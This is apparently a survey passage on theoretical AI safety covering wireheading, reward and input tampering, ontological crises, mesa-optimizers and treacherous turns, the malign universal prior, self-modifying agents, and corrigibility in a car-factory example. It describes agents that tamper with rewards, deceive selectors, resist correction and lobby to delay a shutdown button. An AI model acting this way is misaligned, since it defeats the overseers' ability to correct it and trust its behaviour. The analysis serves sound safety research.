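In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains an on/off switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action matched the switch's present position. If it watches the switch, it can predict three positions in four and has to guess the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps a delusion box running, it can't see the switch and its average drops to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

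Suppose the agent instead earned 1 when its last action matched the observed position. It could program the box to show its last guess and earn 1 every time, which is more than 0.875. The two utility functions give the same score as long as nobody tampers with the sensors, so a designer who tested the agent without a box could not tell them apart.

Hibbard showed only by example that such agents avoid delusion, and his reasoning depends on the agent needing new information. An agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observations, so it has no reason to keep the box off. The agent's model also has to be correct. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

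Hibbard acknowledged another drawback. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot refer directly to the model's variables. It has to contain specifications that the agent will later match to parts of whatever model it learns. To specify a person, for example, a designer might supply a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, or several things do, the agent fails or has to keep searching. The matching part may also change if the agent keeps learning.

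Specifications are even harder to write when the designer cannot read the model. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed an agent that learns its utility function from rewards but is not allowed to take actions that make the rewards untrustworthy. The agent has two sets of beliefs about the reward in a state $s$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensors will report $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility function assigns $r$ to that state. The agent may take an action only if $B$ and $C$ agree in every state that could result.

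Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the chess agent doesn't yet know which positions count as wins, so $C$ gives each reward a probability of 1/3. If the agent jammed its sensor at 1, $B$ would give that reading a probability of 1, and this mismatch with $C$ rules the action out. Everitt and Hutter proved that among the permitted actions, the agent gains nothing from flattering evidence. This is the kind of constraint on beliefs that Yudkowsky asked for, and the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering. However, the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and how to make $B$ and $C$ consistent in a robust way remained an open question.

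### When the model is replaced

A utility function based on a model can lose its meaning when the agent finds a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects the agent uses to describe its environment. The paper gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in it at all. The agent then has probabilities for the new states but utilities only for the old ones, so it cannot multiply them to calculate expected utility.

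An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its utility depends only on its observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same whatever model it uses. But such agents use the delusion box. De Blanc rejected this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about.

His proposal was to translate the utility function. If $O_0$ is the old set of states, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ the old utility function, he looks for a map $\phi$ from $O_1$ to $O_0$ and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The map can be probabilistic, in which case the new state gets an average. To find it, de Blanc also looks for a map back, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to imitate the other as closely as possible:

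$$\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1} \approx T_0^x, \qquad A_0\phi \approx A_1, \qquad A_1\phi^{-1} \approx A_0$$

The matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving between states when the agent takes action $x$, and $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The first condition requires that if we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, we get nearly the same prediction as from the new model.

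De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program, run ten times, produced the map in the second column below. The goal of De Blanc's agent was to stand at the right end, and the last two columns show the same map applied to other goals.

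| New square | Matching old square | Right end worth 1 | Old square 3 worth 1 | Old squares worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the new right end, as one would hope. An agent that wanted to stand on the third square would go to the fourth, because the map preserves "next to the right end" and not "third from the left". Its designer might have meant either. In the last column, a utility that rose evenly along the old corridor now rises by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which the designer did not specify.

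De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Because the map depends only on how states behave, it could not distinguish two old states that had different utilities but were interchangeable in every prediction.

The map $\phi$ needs as much protection as the utility function. If someone locked the original utilities but edited $\phi$ to swap the two ends of the corridor, the agent would walk to the left end.

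### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

An agent can raise its reward dishonestly by changing the reward function or by falsifying the function's input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates these problems with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and other variables as circles, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

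In simplified form, three paths lead from a first action $A_1$ to the next reward $R_2$:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Designers want the agent to use the path through the state of the world, $S_2$. Using the path through the reward function's parameters, $\Theta^R_2$, is reward-function tampering. Using the path through $\Theta^O_2$ is input tampering, in which the agent changes the relationship between the world and the observation $O_2$. The delusion box is an example of input tampering.

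Everitt and colleagues illustrated tampering with the reward function in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks until the agent walks past the user, who then corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects both.

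One solution, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimization. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the left-hand sum below, in which each future state is rated by the function in place at that time. The modified agent maximizes the right-hand sum, which uses today's function throughout:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

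Making a future reward function more generous no longer helps, for the same reason that Gandhi's present values lead him to refuse the pill. But the future function will determine the agent's later actions, and an agent that takes this into account when planning will try to preserve its current function. (Everitt's earlier work called such agents realistic.) In the grid, this agent avoids the user, so it keeps its mistaken reward function and goes on gathering rocks.

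The other version plans as if it would keep using its current reward function for all its later choices. It has no incentive to alter or protect the function, so it doesn't avoid the user, and it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Both results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

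Neither version prevents input tampering. In a second grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. An agent that sticks to its current reward function can still cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and move its view to the goal area.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues considered a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of what it has learned about the world. A sensible agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens knows they are fake, so they should not raise its reward.

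Another predictive model may represent the same belief differently, which is dangerous if the reward depends on the representation. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and 10% confident that it is in state 2. One model may represent this as (0.9, 0.1), and another, which lists the states in reverse order, as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward equals the first number, switching models cuts it from 0.9 to 0.1 although the agent's belief hasn't changed. This is a small ontological crisis, and the correct translation between the models swaps the two numbers.

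Everitt and colleagues concluded that their agents would not give themselves pleasant beliefs, even though their reward depends on what they believe. The agents rate the future with the beliefs that their current predictive model would produce, not those of a corrupted later model. If an agent considers how a new model would change its later choices, it may have an incentive to preserve the model it has. It could also accept a new model if its reward function changed to match, much as offsetting changes to probabilities and utilities left the traveller's preferences intact.

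An incentive to preserve the model could be harmful if the model is poor, since the agent might resist training that would make it more accurate. Hibbard's agent avoids this by choosing its model with a fixed rule applied to its recorded history. It doesn't use its old model to predict whether a new one would be worth having, because the old model is poorly suited to making that prediction.

An agent that plans as if it would always use its current model has no incentive to influence future models, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Its beliefs can then be a sound basis for reward, but only if the reward function interprets them correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek beliefs that the function misinterprets. Such an agent will accept retraining, but it also has no reason to stop a bug from corrupting its predictions, so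 its designers have to protect the model themselves.

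## Internal components with aims of their own

An agent can have accurate beliefs and a utility function that evaluates them correctly, and still act against its goal because the part that decides which actions to consider is faulty. AIXI has no such part, since by definition it compares every possible action. An agent that runs on a real computer has too many possible actions to compare, so it needs components that split problems up, search for plans and carry them out.

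Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term subsystem alignment for the problem of keeping an agent's internal components from working against the agent or each other. The agents they describe are part of their environment and made of parts that can change, unlike AIXI, which acts on its environment from outside. In one example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent may then suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

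### The module that proposes plans

An agent might have a proposer, a module that searches for plans and passes three of them to the utility function. If the proposer finds four plans, worth 90, 40, 35 and 20 to the agent, and withholds the best one, the agent will choose the plan worth 40 and get 50 less than it could have. The proposer determines the outcome even though the utility function rates the three plans correctly and the comparison picks the highest-rated one.

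If no two plans have the same value, a proposer that must always show the agent three plans can get any plan adopted except the two worst, by listing it with two that are worse. With a thousand plans, it can get any of 998 adopted. The agent can limit the damage by adding a fixed option of its own, such as doing nothing, to every list. If doing nothing is worth 30, the agent will never accept a plan worth less than that, but the proposer can still leave a plan worth 90 off the list.

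This agent's goal would pass a careless test for causal effectiveness. If someone raised the value of the plan worth 35 to 60, the agent would switch to it. But raising the withheld plan from 90 to 900 would change nothing. Comparing forecasts with results wouldn't expose the proposer either, because the agent expects 40 and gets 40. (A proposer that misdescribes its plans is easier to catch, since the results differ from the forecast. With a plan that destroys the world, that comes too late.)

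The agent could check on the proposer by generating some plans at random. If one possible plan in a hundred is worth 90 or more, a sample of 300 will include at least one such plan about 95% of the time. If only one in a billion is, the agent would need a sample of about three billion for the same chance. Agents need proposers because good plans are usually rare, and the rarer they are, the larger the sample this check requires.

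A proposer with no aims could also withhold the same plan because of a bug. But random losses usually do little harm. If the proposer drops each plan with a probability of 1%, the agent misses the plan worth 90 one time in a hundred and loses about 0.5 on average. If the proposer withholds only one plan in a hundred, but always the best one, the agent loses 50 every time.

### Filters, caches and executors

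Other components can also decide the outcome. A filter that removes plans before the comparison has much the same power as the proposer, and a filter that acts after the comparison works like the veto in the make/idle agent.

A cache stores past decisions so that the agent doesn't have to work them out again. If the make/idle agent stored "make" before its machine wore out, the cache will keep returning "make" even when a new comparison would favor idling. Some component also has to match new situations to old ones, and that component can trigger any decision in the cache by matching them wrongly.

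An executor turns the chosen plan into detailed actions. If the plan is to buy steel but doesn't name a supplier, the executor picks one. The plan's utility might be 40 with one supplier and 15 with another, but the agent never uses its utility function to compare them. A fully specified plan would prevent this, but working one out in advance would take a lot of computation.

Yudkowsky required an invariant on every element that can alter a policy before it becomes motor output, which covers all these components.

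### How a search can create an optimizer

Designers have good reasons to give components narrower goals than the agent's own. For example, an agent that builds houses may need a module for stairs. A module that optimizes only for stairs may spoil the house, but giving it the whole goal of building good houses saves no work, because the module then duplicates the agent. Demski and Garrabrant would like the module to value stairs only as parts of houses, but they don't know how to specify this in general. It is also hard to get a module to do a task rather than merely convince the rest of the agent that it is doing it.

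Demski and Garrabrant think these problems may be manageable for components that people design or that the agent sets up deliberately. Components found by a search are harder to manage. Machine learning researchers usually find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system themselves. If the search covers enough possible programs, the one it selects may itself search for ways to score well on some objective. They credit Yudkowsky with noticing the problem and Hubinger and colleagues with describing it in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The outer search is called the base optimizer, and the optimizer it finds is called a mesa-optimizer, from "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

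A base optimizer and the optimizer it finds can have different objectives because the base optimizer checks only results. If it selects for making pizza, it may find an optimizer whose objective is to knead dough and chop ingredients. That objective must have produced good pizza in the cases the base optimizer checked, or it would have selected another candidate. The new objective will probably also be easier to pursue than the original, since repeating the original search would be pointless. In a new situation, an agent with this objective may keep kneading when nobody needs more dough.

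A more capable mesa-optimizer could recognize that it is being selected. It would then have a reason to score well until selection ended and pursue its own objective afterwards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Ordinary testing is poor protection against this. If failures occurred at random, a thousand trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. The same trials would show much less about a component that fails only when it judges that the test has ended.

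Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let $B(L)$ be the longest such delay. To be certain from watching it run that an arbitrary program of length $L$ will never print 0, an observer would have to see more than $B(L)$ ones. $B(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of length $L$ doesn't help, because $B(L)$ divided by an exponential number of programs still grows faster than any computable function. The argument applies to programs that nobody can read, since the problem would be easy if people could inspect and understand the code.

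Demski and Garrabrant cite evolution as evidence that such optimizers are possible. Evolution selected organisms for reproduction, but it produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception to pursue them. The example shows that a search can produce an optimizer with objectives that differ from the search's, but one case is little evidence of how often this would happen in machine learning.

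A self-modifying agent takes this risk whenever it replaces a component with the best candidate from a search. Suppose it tests two new proposers on a hundred old problems. One is honest and finds plans worth 60 on average. The other is better at searching but has an objective of its own, and it offers plans worth 75 while the test lasts. An agent that chooses by test score will install the second, expecting to gain 15 per decision.

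### The malign universal prior

A predictor can contain optimizers too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this is true of the universal prior, which AIXI uses. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument in more detail. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The prior favours short programs, however long they take to run. A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there.
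2. The inhabitants may discover that their universe is a simple program. They could then infer that events in it affect the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
3. Some of them may want influence over other universes. They simulate those universes, look for important decisions that depend on the prior, and arrange for their own universe to output the data that the decision-maker will observe.
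4. Their program predicts correctly, so it keeps its weight. When the decision arrives, they output a false prediction that favours the choice they want.

The manipulators can change the agent's choice with only part of the weight. Suppose the agent can choose a plan truly worth 90 or one truly worth 40, but under the manipulators' hypothesis the first is worth 0 and the second 100. If $w$ is the weight of that hypothesis, the agent values the first plan at $90(1-w)$ and the second at $100w + 40(1-w)$. It picks the worse plan once $w$ exceeds 1/3.

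Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then lie without anyone writing the lie into it, because the lie follows from the aims of the beings that the program simulates. Xu offers this as a reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that is always honest.

The weight of such programs depends on their length, with each extra bit halving it. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a universe where life could evolve. His estimate is about 16, with a range of 10 to 1,000, compared with at least a megabyte for the observations that lead up to an important decision. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because a program 1,000 bytes longer than an equally accurate honest one would have only $2^{-8000}$ of its weight. The manipulators' program has to make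 up for those extra bytes by being shorter elsewhere.

The manipulators' program could save some bits by concentrating on particular targets. Xu guesses that the manipulators would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand, which together would save about 30 to 40 bits. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a related saving. An honest program must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the agent's observations come from. The universal prior doesn't assume that the observations reach a computer or a living thing, so they could just as well come from inside a star. Manipulators target only decision-makers, which narrows down the location using few extra bits. Their program therefore has an advantage if specifying their universe takes fewer bits than this saves.

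It is also unclear whether the inhabitants could control their program's output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* points out that the rules for writing output can be independent of anything that happens inside the simulated universe. If there are 80 output instructions and each could take one of three forms, there are $3^{80}$ (about $10^{38}$) possibilities, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is right. Christiano answered that an honest program also needs an unusual output rule, since it has to read data from one particular camera. The manipulators could write their message in many places at once, such as in giant clumps of matter or extreme high-energy events, and he thinks far more output rules would pick up one of these than the camera. A civilization that made the attempt with only 1% probability would lose just 7 bits of weight.

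*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (Nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different objection. Nothing inside a computable universe can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants could influence it but couldn't predict how it would be used. They could study approximations to it and predict how those would be used, but people with real decisions to make would prefer approximations that favour fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow, so the inhabitants couldn't influence those approximations. A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a perfect simulation, just as an expert advising a government can guess which arguments will win its trust without building a copy of the government.

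Wyeth was once sceptical of the argument but came to think it is not obviously flawed. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, evolve life early, have plenty of computing power and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference.

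In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to go to war with aliens. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But if the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its answer will depend on what it expects the people running the simulation to do.

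The objection about speed seems strongest for agents that someone could actually build, because they lack the computing power to simulate universes. It is weaker against a compact predictor with its own objective, which can run without simulating a universe. Nostalgebraist's commenter described the malign prior as the mesa-optimizer problem applied to an idealized predictor. Real prediction methods rarely make the best use of their computing time, so a search over hypotheses may find a more efficient predictor, which could have its own aims.

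### Three possible invariants

Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent that cannot avoid creating intelligent subsystems must keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. A self-modifying agent might maintain any of these conditions as an invariant.

Full alignment would mean that no component optimizes for anything except the whole agent's utility. This rules out the money-maker and the dishonest proposer, but it gives up much of the benefit of dividing the work, because the stairs module must now understand houses. The invariant is also hard to verify, because "optimizes" has no precise definition that an agent could apply to arbitrary code, and testing cannot establish what code that nobody understands is optimizing for. Even a component that shares the agent's utility function can work against it by mistake. If the proposer wrongly estimates that the plan worth 90 is worth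 10, it may leave the plan out in order to help. A rewrite could break the invariant by installing a component found by search, as with the two candidate proposers, or by giving one component a new world model that changes how it interprets the shared goal.

Containment would require every path to output to pass through the comparison of utilities. The agent would have to give up executors with any discretion and recheck every cached decision, which is slow. An off switch would need an exemption. The plan worth 40 did go through the comparison, so this invariant would not have stopped the proposer. Containment would also need a rule about where plans come from, such as requiring at least two independent searches to contribute. And an agent that is part of its environment has no well-defined boundary where output begins. A component could affect the world through the heat it generates or through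 logs that engineers read. Self-modification for ordinary efficiency could also break the invariant. A cache added to save time creates a path around the comparison, even if the cache is accurate when installed.

The remaining option is to keep every component too weak to do harm. But a proposer that cannot recognize which plans to hide may also be unable to find good ones, which would make the agent less capable. Small losses can also add up. If twenty components in a row each lose 5% of the value the agent could have had, it keeps only about 36%. Whether a component is weak enough also depends on how strong the others are. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to do well. They admit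 that real agents don't divide so neatly, but they recommend designs that stay safe when some parts become much stronger than others. Self-improvement makes such imbalances likely, because some components are easier to upgrade. If the agent makes its proposer ten times better at searching and leaves the checker unchanged, a proposer that was too weak to deceive the checker may become able to do so.

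## An agent that can rewrite its policy or its utility function

An agent that upgrades its proposer or adds a cache chooses what kind of agent will act in its place from then on. Omohundro expected capable agents to choose well because they would judge each rewrite by their present goals. Whether an agent judges rewrites that way depends on the formula it uses to value the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three such formulas for agents that can rewrite themselves at will and finds that only one is safe.

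### A model in which every action picks a successor

The setting is much like AIXI's, but a utility function replaces the reward. The function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history of actions and percepts (what the agent receives from its environment). With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

AIXI's actions affect only its environment. In the new model, each action has two parts:

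$$a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks its present policy again. (Strictly, it picks a name for a policy, such as the text of a program. Every policy is a rule for choosing actions, and every action includes a choice of policy, so there are always more policies than names.)

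The model covers anything the agent does to itself that changes its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning agent still follows one rule that maps its whole history to an action, even though it may later respond differently to the same position.

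In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its successor then does whatever is best by the new function. The agent can still bring about any change in its behaviour, because any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as the function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

### Whose goals judge the future, and whose policy acts in it

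To compare rewrites, the agent needs a value function, which estimates how much utility will follow from each action. A fixed agent has only one utility function and one policy to use in this estimate. A self-modifying agent may have different ones tomorrow, which raises two questions. Does it judge tomorrow's events with today's utility function or tomorrow's? And does it predict tomorrow's actions using today's policy or the policy it is about to install?

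Everitt and colleagues defined hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents by their answers. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a_t$ the action under consideration, and $h'$ the history after the world action and the next percept. The three value functions are

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\right]$$

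$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right]$$

Each $Q$ is the utility of the next step plus the discounted value $V$ of everything after it. The hedonistic agent judges each step with the utility function installed at that step. The other two use the present function $u_t$ for the whole future. The ignorant agent predicts that its present policy $\pi$ will choose all its later actions, while the realistic agent predicts that the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ will choose them.

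Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it last received, which depends on making legal moves and winning. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

To see how the agents differ, suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step on average while it tries to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares which moves it makes. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The agent can make its usual move and edit its utility function in the same step.

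| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | edits |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | leaves it alone |

The realistic agent values the edit at 1.4, which is its actual value under the original goal. The agent still earns 0.5 for the present move, and its indifferent successor then earns 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1, or 0.9 after discounting.

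### Why the hedonistic and ignorant agents fail

By Theorem 14, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to install the utility function that always returns 1. No policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a policy that installs this function at every step reaches that maximum whatever actions it takes in the world. The agent can therefore play chess badly and still get the maximum value.

Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its successor will act, so foresight doesn't help. Such an agent would see that it was about to become hopeless at chess, but would give each lost game the perfect score of 1. In the worst case, its successor cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and may be hard to stop. The successor could instead be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues did not work out which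 conditions lead to which result.

The ignorant agent has no such incentive. By Theorem 15, it assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at some step. The agent's value formula never uses the successor to predict anything, so changing the successor changes none of the terms. The theorem assumes that policies, beliefs and utilities don't depend on past edits. The agent may edit itself or not, depending on how it breaks ties.

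Indifference to self-modification is dangerous because even a small advantage can lead the agent to modify itself. If driving over a rock would save an ignorant rover one second but wreck its computer, the rover would drive over it, because it predicts that it will go on driving as well as before. Designers who picture an agent as separate from its world tend to build ignorant agents, but knowledge of self-modification isn't enough to prevent this problem. An agent could accurately model the effect of every edit and still choose its actions with a value function that doesn't use that model.

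These results make precise Yudkowsky's point about banning changes to the utility function. If a designer locks the hedonistic agent's utility function, so that $u_{t+1}$ always equals $u_t$, the agent's formula becomes the same as the ignorant agent's. The lock prevents the agent from awarding itself perfect scores, but the agent becomes indifferent to which policy it installs. It could replace its chess-playing policy with one that types random letters while leaving its utility function intact.

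### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless edits

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose starting policy $\pi_1$ is the best one by the realistic value function. However many times this agent rewrites itself, the policy $\pi_t$ in force at step $t$ picks an action just as good, by the original utility function, as the one $\pi_1$ would have picked:

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

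The proof is by induction. Assume that the current policy chooses optimally, including when it chooses its successor. Suppose one candidate successor would choose suboptimally after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept a probability above zero, so this mistake makes the candidate worth strictly less than $\pi_1$, which would choose optimally after every percept. Installing the candidate would therefore be suboptimal, so the current policy would not do it. The next policy therefore also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to its successor.

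Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it has other optimal policies that ruin it. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

The realistic agent can still rewrite itself, for example by installing a faster program that chooses the same actions. Its utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification to keep it safe, which is useful because a penalty that didn't also discourage improvements would be hard to write.

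Informal versions of the Gandhi argument, such as the one in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, require only that the agent maximize its utility function and predict when an action will alter that function. The far-sighted hedonistic agent does both and still chooses to edit its utility function. To preserve its goals, an agent must keep judging the future by its current utility function and predicting how each edit will change its later actions, through every rewrite. Both requirements concern how the agent evaluates its options, which locking the utility function doesn't affect.

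### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem requires modification-independence: the agent's beliefs about the next percept, and the utility of a history, depend on world actions and percepts but not on edits. The world must therefore respond only to the agent's actions, not to changes in its code. This assumption is reasonable for a program whose internals nobody can see. It fails in Shulman's case, where an opponent can see that the agent has modified itself to value retaliation and so leaves it alone.

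The agent must also know exactly what each edit would do. Everitt and colleagues considered relaxing this requirement an important next step, because a real agent would have to learn the effects of its edits.

The agent can rewrite its policy or its utility function, but the model contains no action that replaces its belief distribution. The agent learns by applying the same distribution to a longer history.

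Deliberate changes of belief still fit the model, because new beliefs matter only through the actions they lead to. Suppose the chess agent considers installing a forecasting module that underrates its opponent's queen. In the model, this is a change of policy. The agent predicts from its present beliefs that its successor would lose games, so it refuses, much as an agent with ordinary beliefs refuses the dogmatic prior. It would not object to a rewrite like the traveller's, which leaves every choice the same.

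An agent can still make a bad edit if the beliefs it uses to judge edits are corrupted without its noticing. Suppose a disk error makes the chess agent predict that its successor would earn 0.9 per step after the "always 1" edit, when the true figure is 0.1. The edit now looks worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.6$, which is more than 5, so the agent makes it. Both invariants held, because the agent judged the future by its original utility function and accounted for how its successor would act. The theorem doesn't apply, because its proof assumes that all successors are compared using the same uncorrupted beliefs. An agent that satisfies both invariants therefore still needs some protection for its forecasts, as Yudkowsky required in his entry.

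The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor can contain terrible code for situations it would never bring about. If the chess agent never opens by moving its king's rook's pawn, its successor's replies after that opening could be nonsense without making its play any worse. But if an operator took over for one move and played that pawn, the successor would then play nonsense.

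Theorem 16 doesn't rule out input tampering either. The chess agent's utility function rates rewards, so it would assign high utility if the agent hacked the chess program to report wins.

### What goal preservation costs

A realistic agent keeps following its first utility function, which is a drawback when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say that such an agent may resist correction, learning and exploration.

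In Everitt's later work, the agent that avoided its user and kept gathering rocks was a realistic agent resisting correction. The agent that accepted the correction and gathered diamonds planned like an ignorant agent, assuming that its later choices would follow its present policy. This assumption makes such an agent easy to correct, but it also leaves the ignorant rover free to wreck its computer.

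However, some goals may not lead an agent to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several goals, survival may help with one but hinder the set as a whole. The usual argument that agents will resist shutdown therefore needs assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. For example, a chess agent that valued its designers' approval far more than winning might let them switch it off.

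A less obvious problem with learning about values is that the agent may have an incentive not to learn. Suppose a household agent is 60% confident that its user prefers coffee to tea, and could find out by asking. One design scores coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, and overwrites these scores once the user answers. Asking leads to coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4, so its average under the current scores is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Serving coffee without asking scores 0.6. A realistic agent would therefore modify itself so that it never asks.

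The problem comes from rewriting the utility function as the agent learns. If the function stayed fixed and gave 1 for serving whichever drink the user prefers, asking would have an expected utility of 1 and guessing 0.6. The agent would then have a reason to learn, and its incentive to preserve its goal would lead it to protect that learning.

A self-modifying agent may stop exploring even without a dogmatic prior. If the chess agent explores by making one move in a hundred at random, it expects those moves to lose some games, so it may delete the rule that produces them.

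### Judging a successor by its actions

An agent can be built to accept correction and to protect its willingness to accept it as part of its goal. Holtman (2020) designed one in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calling an agent "corrigible" if it doesn't resist when authorized people change its goals. Like the realistic agent, Holtman's agent predicts what its successor will do and judges the result by its current reward function. Holtman's model also puts the reward function inside the world, where other creatures can change it too.

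Holtman tested the design on a simulated car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. The people press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent influences them. It can do this by building only nine petrol cars and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. To simulate superintelligence, Holtman gave the agent exact knowledge of how its world works and made it always find the best plan.

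Without any correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. In Holtman's standard setting, each lobbying action delays the press by 0.6 of a step. A full step of delay is worth 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. Ignoring discounting, each action therefore gains the agent 6 in exchange for one car worth 2. When each action delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps.

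Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 removed the incentive, but at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Designers could not expect to hit the exact value in advance. Holtman's solution has the agent calculate the balance itself, as a single payment at the moment of the press:

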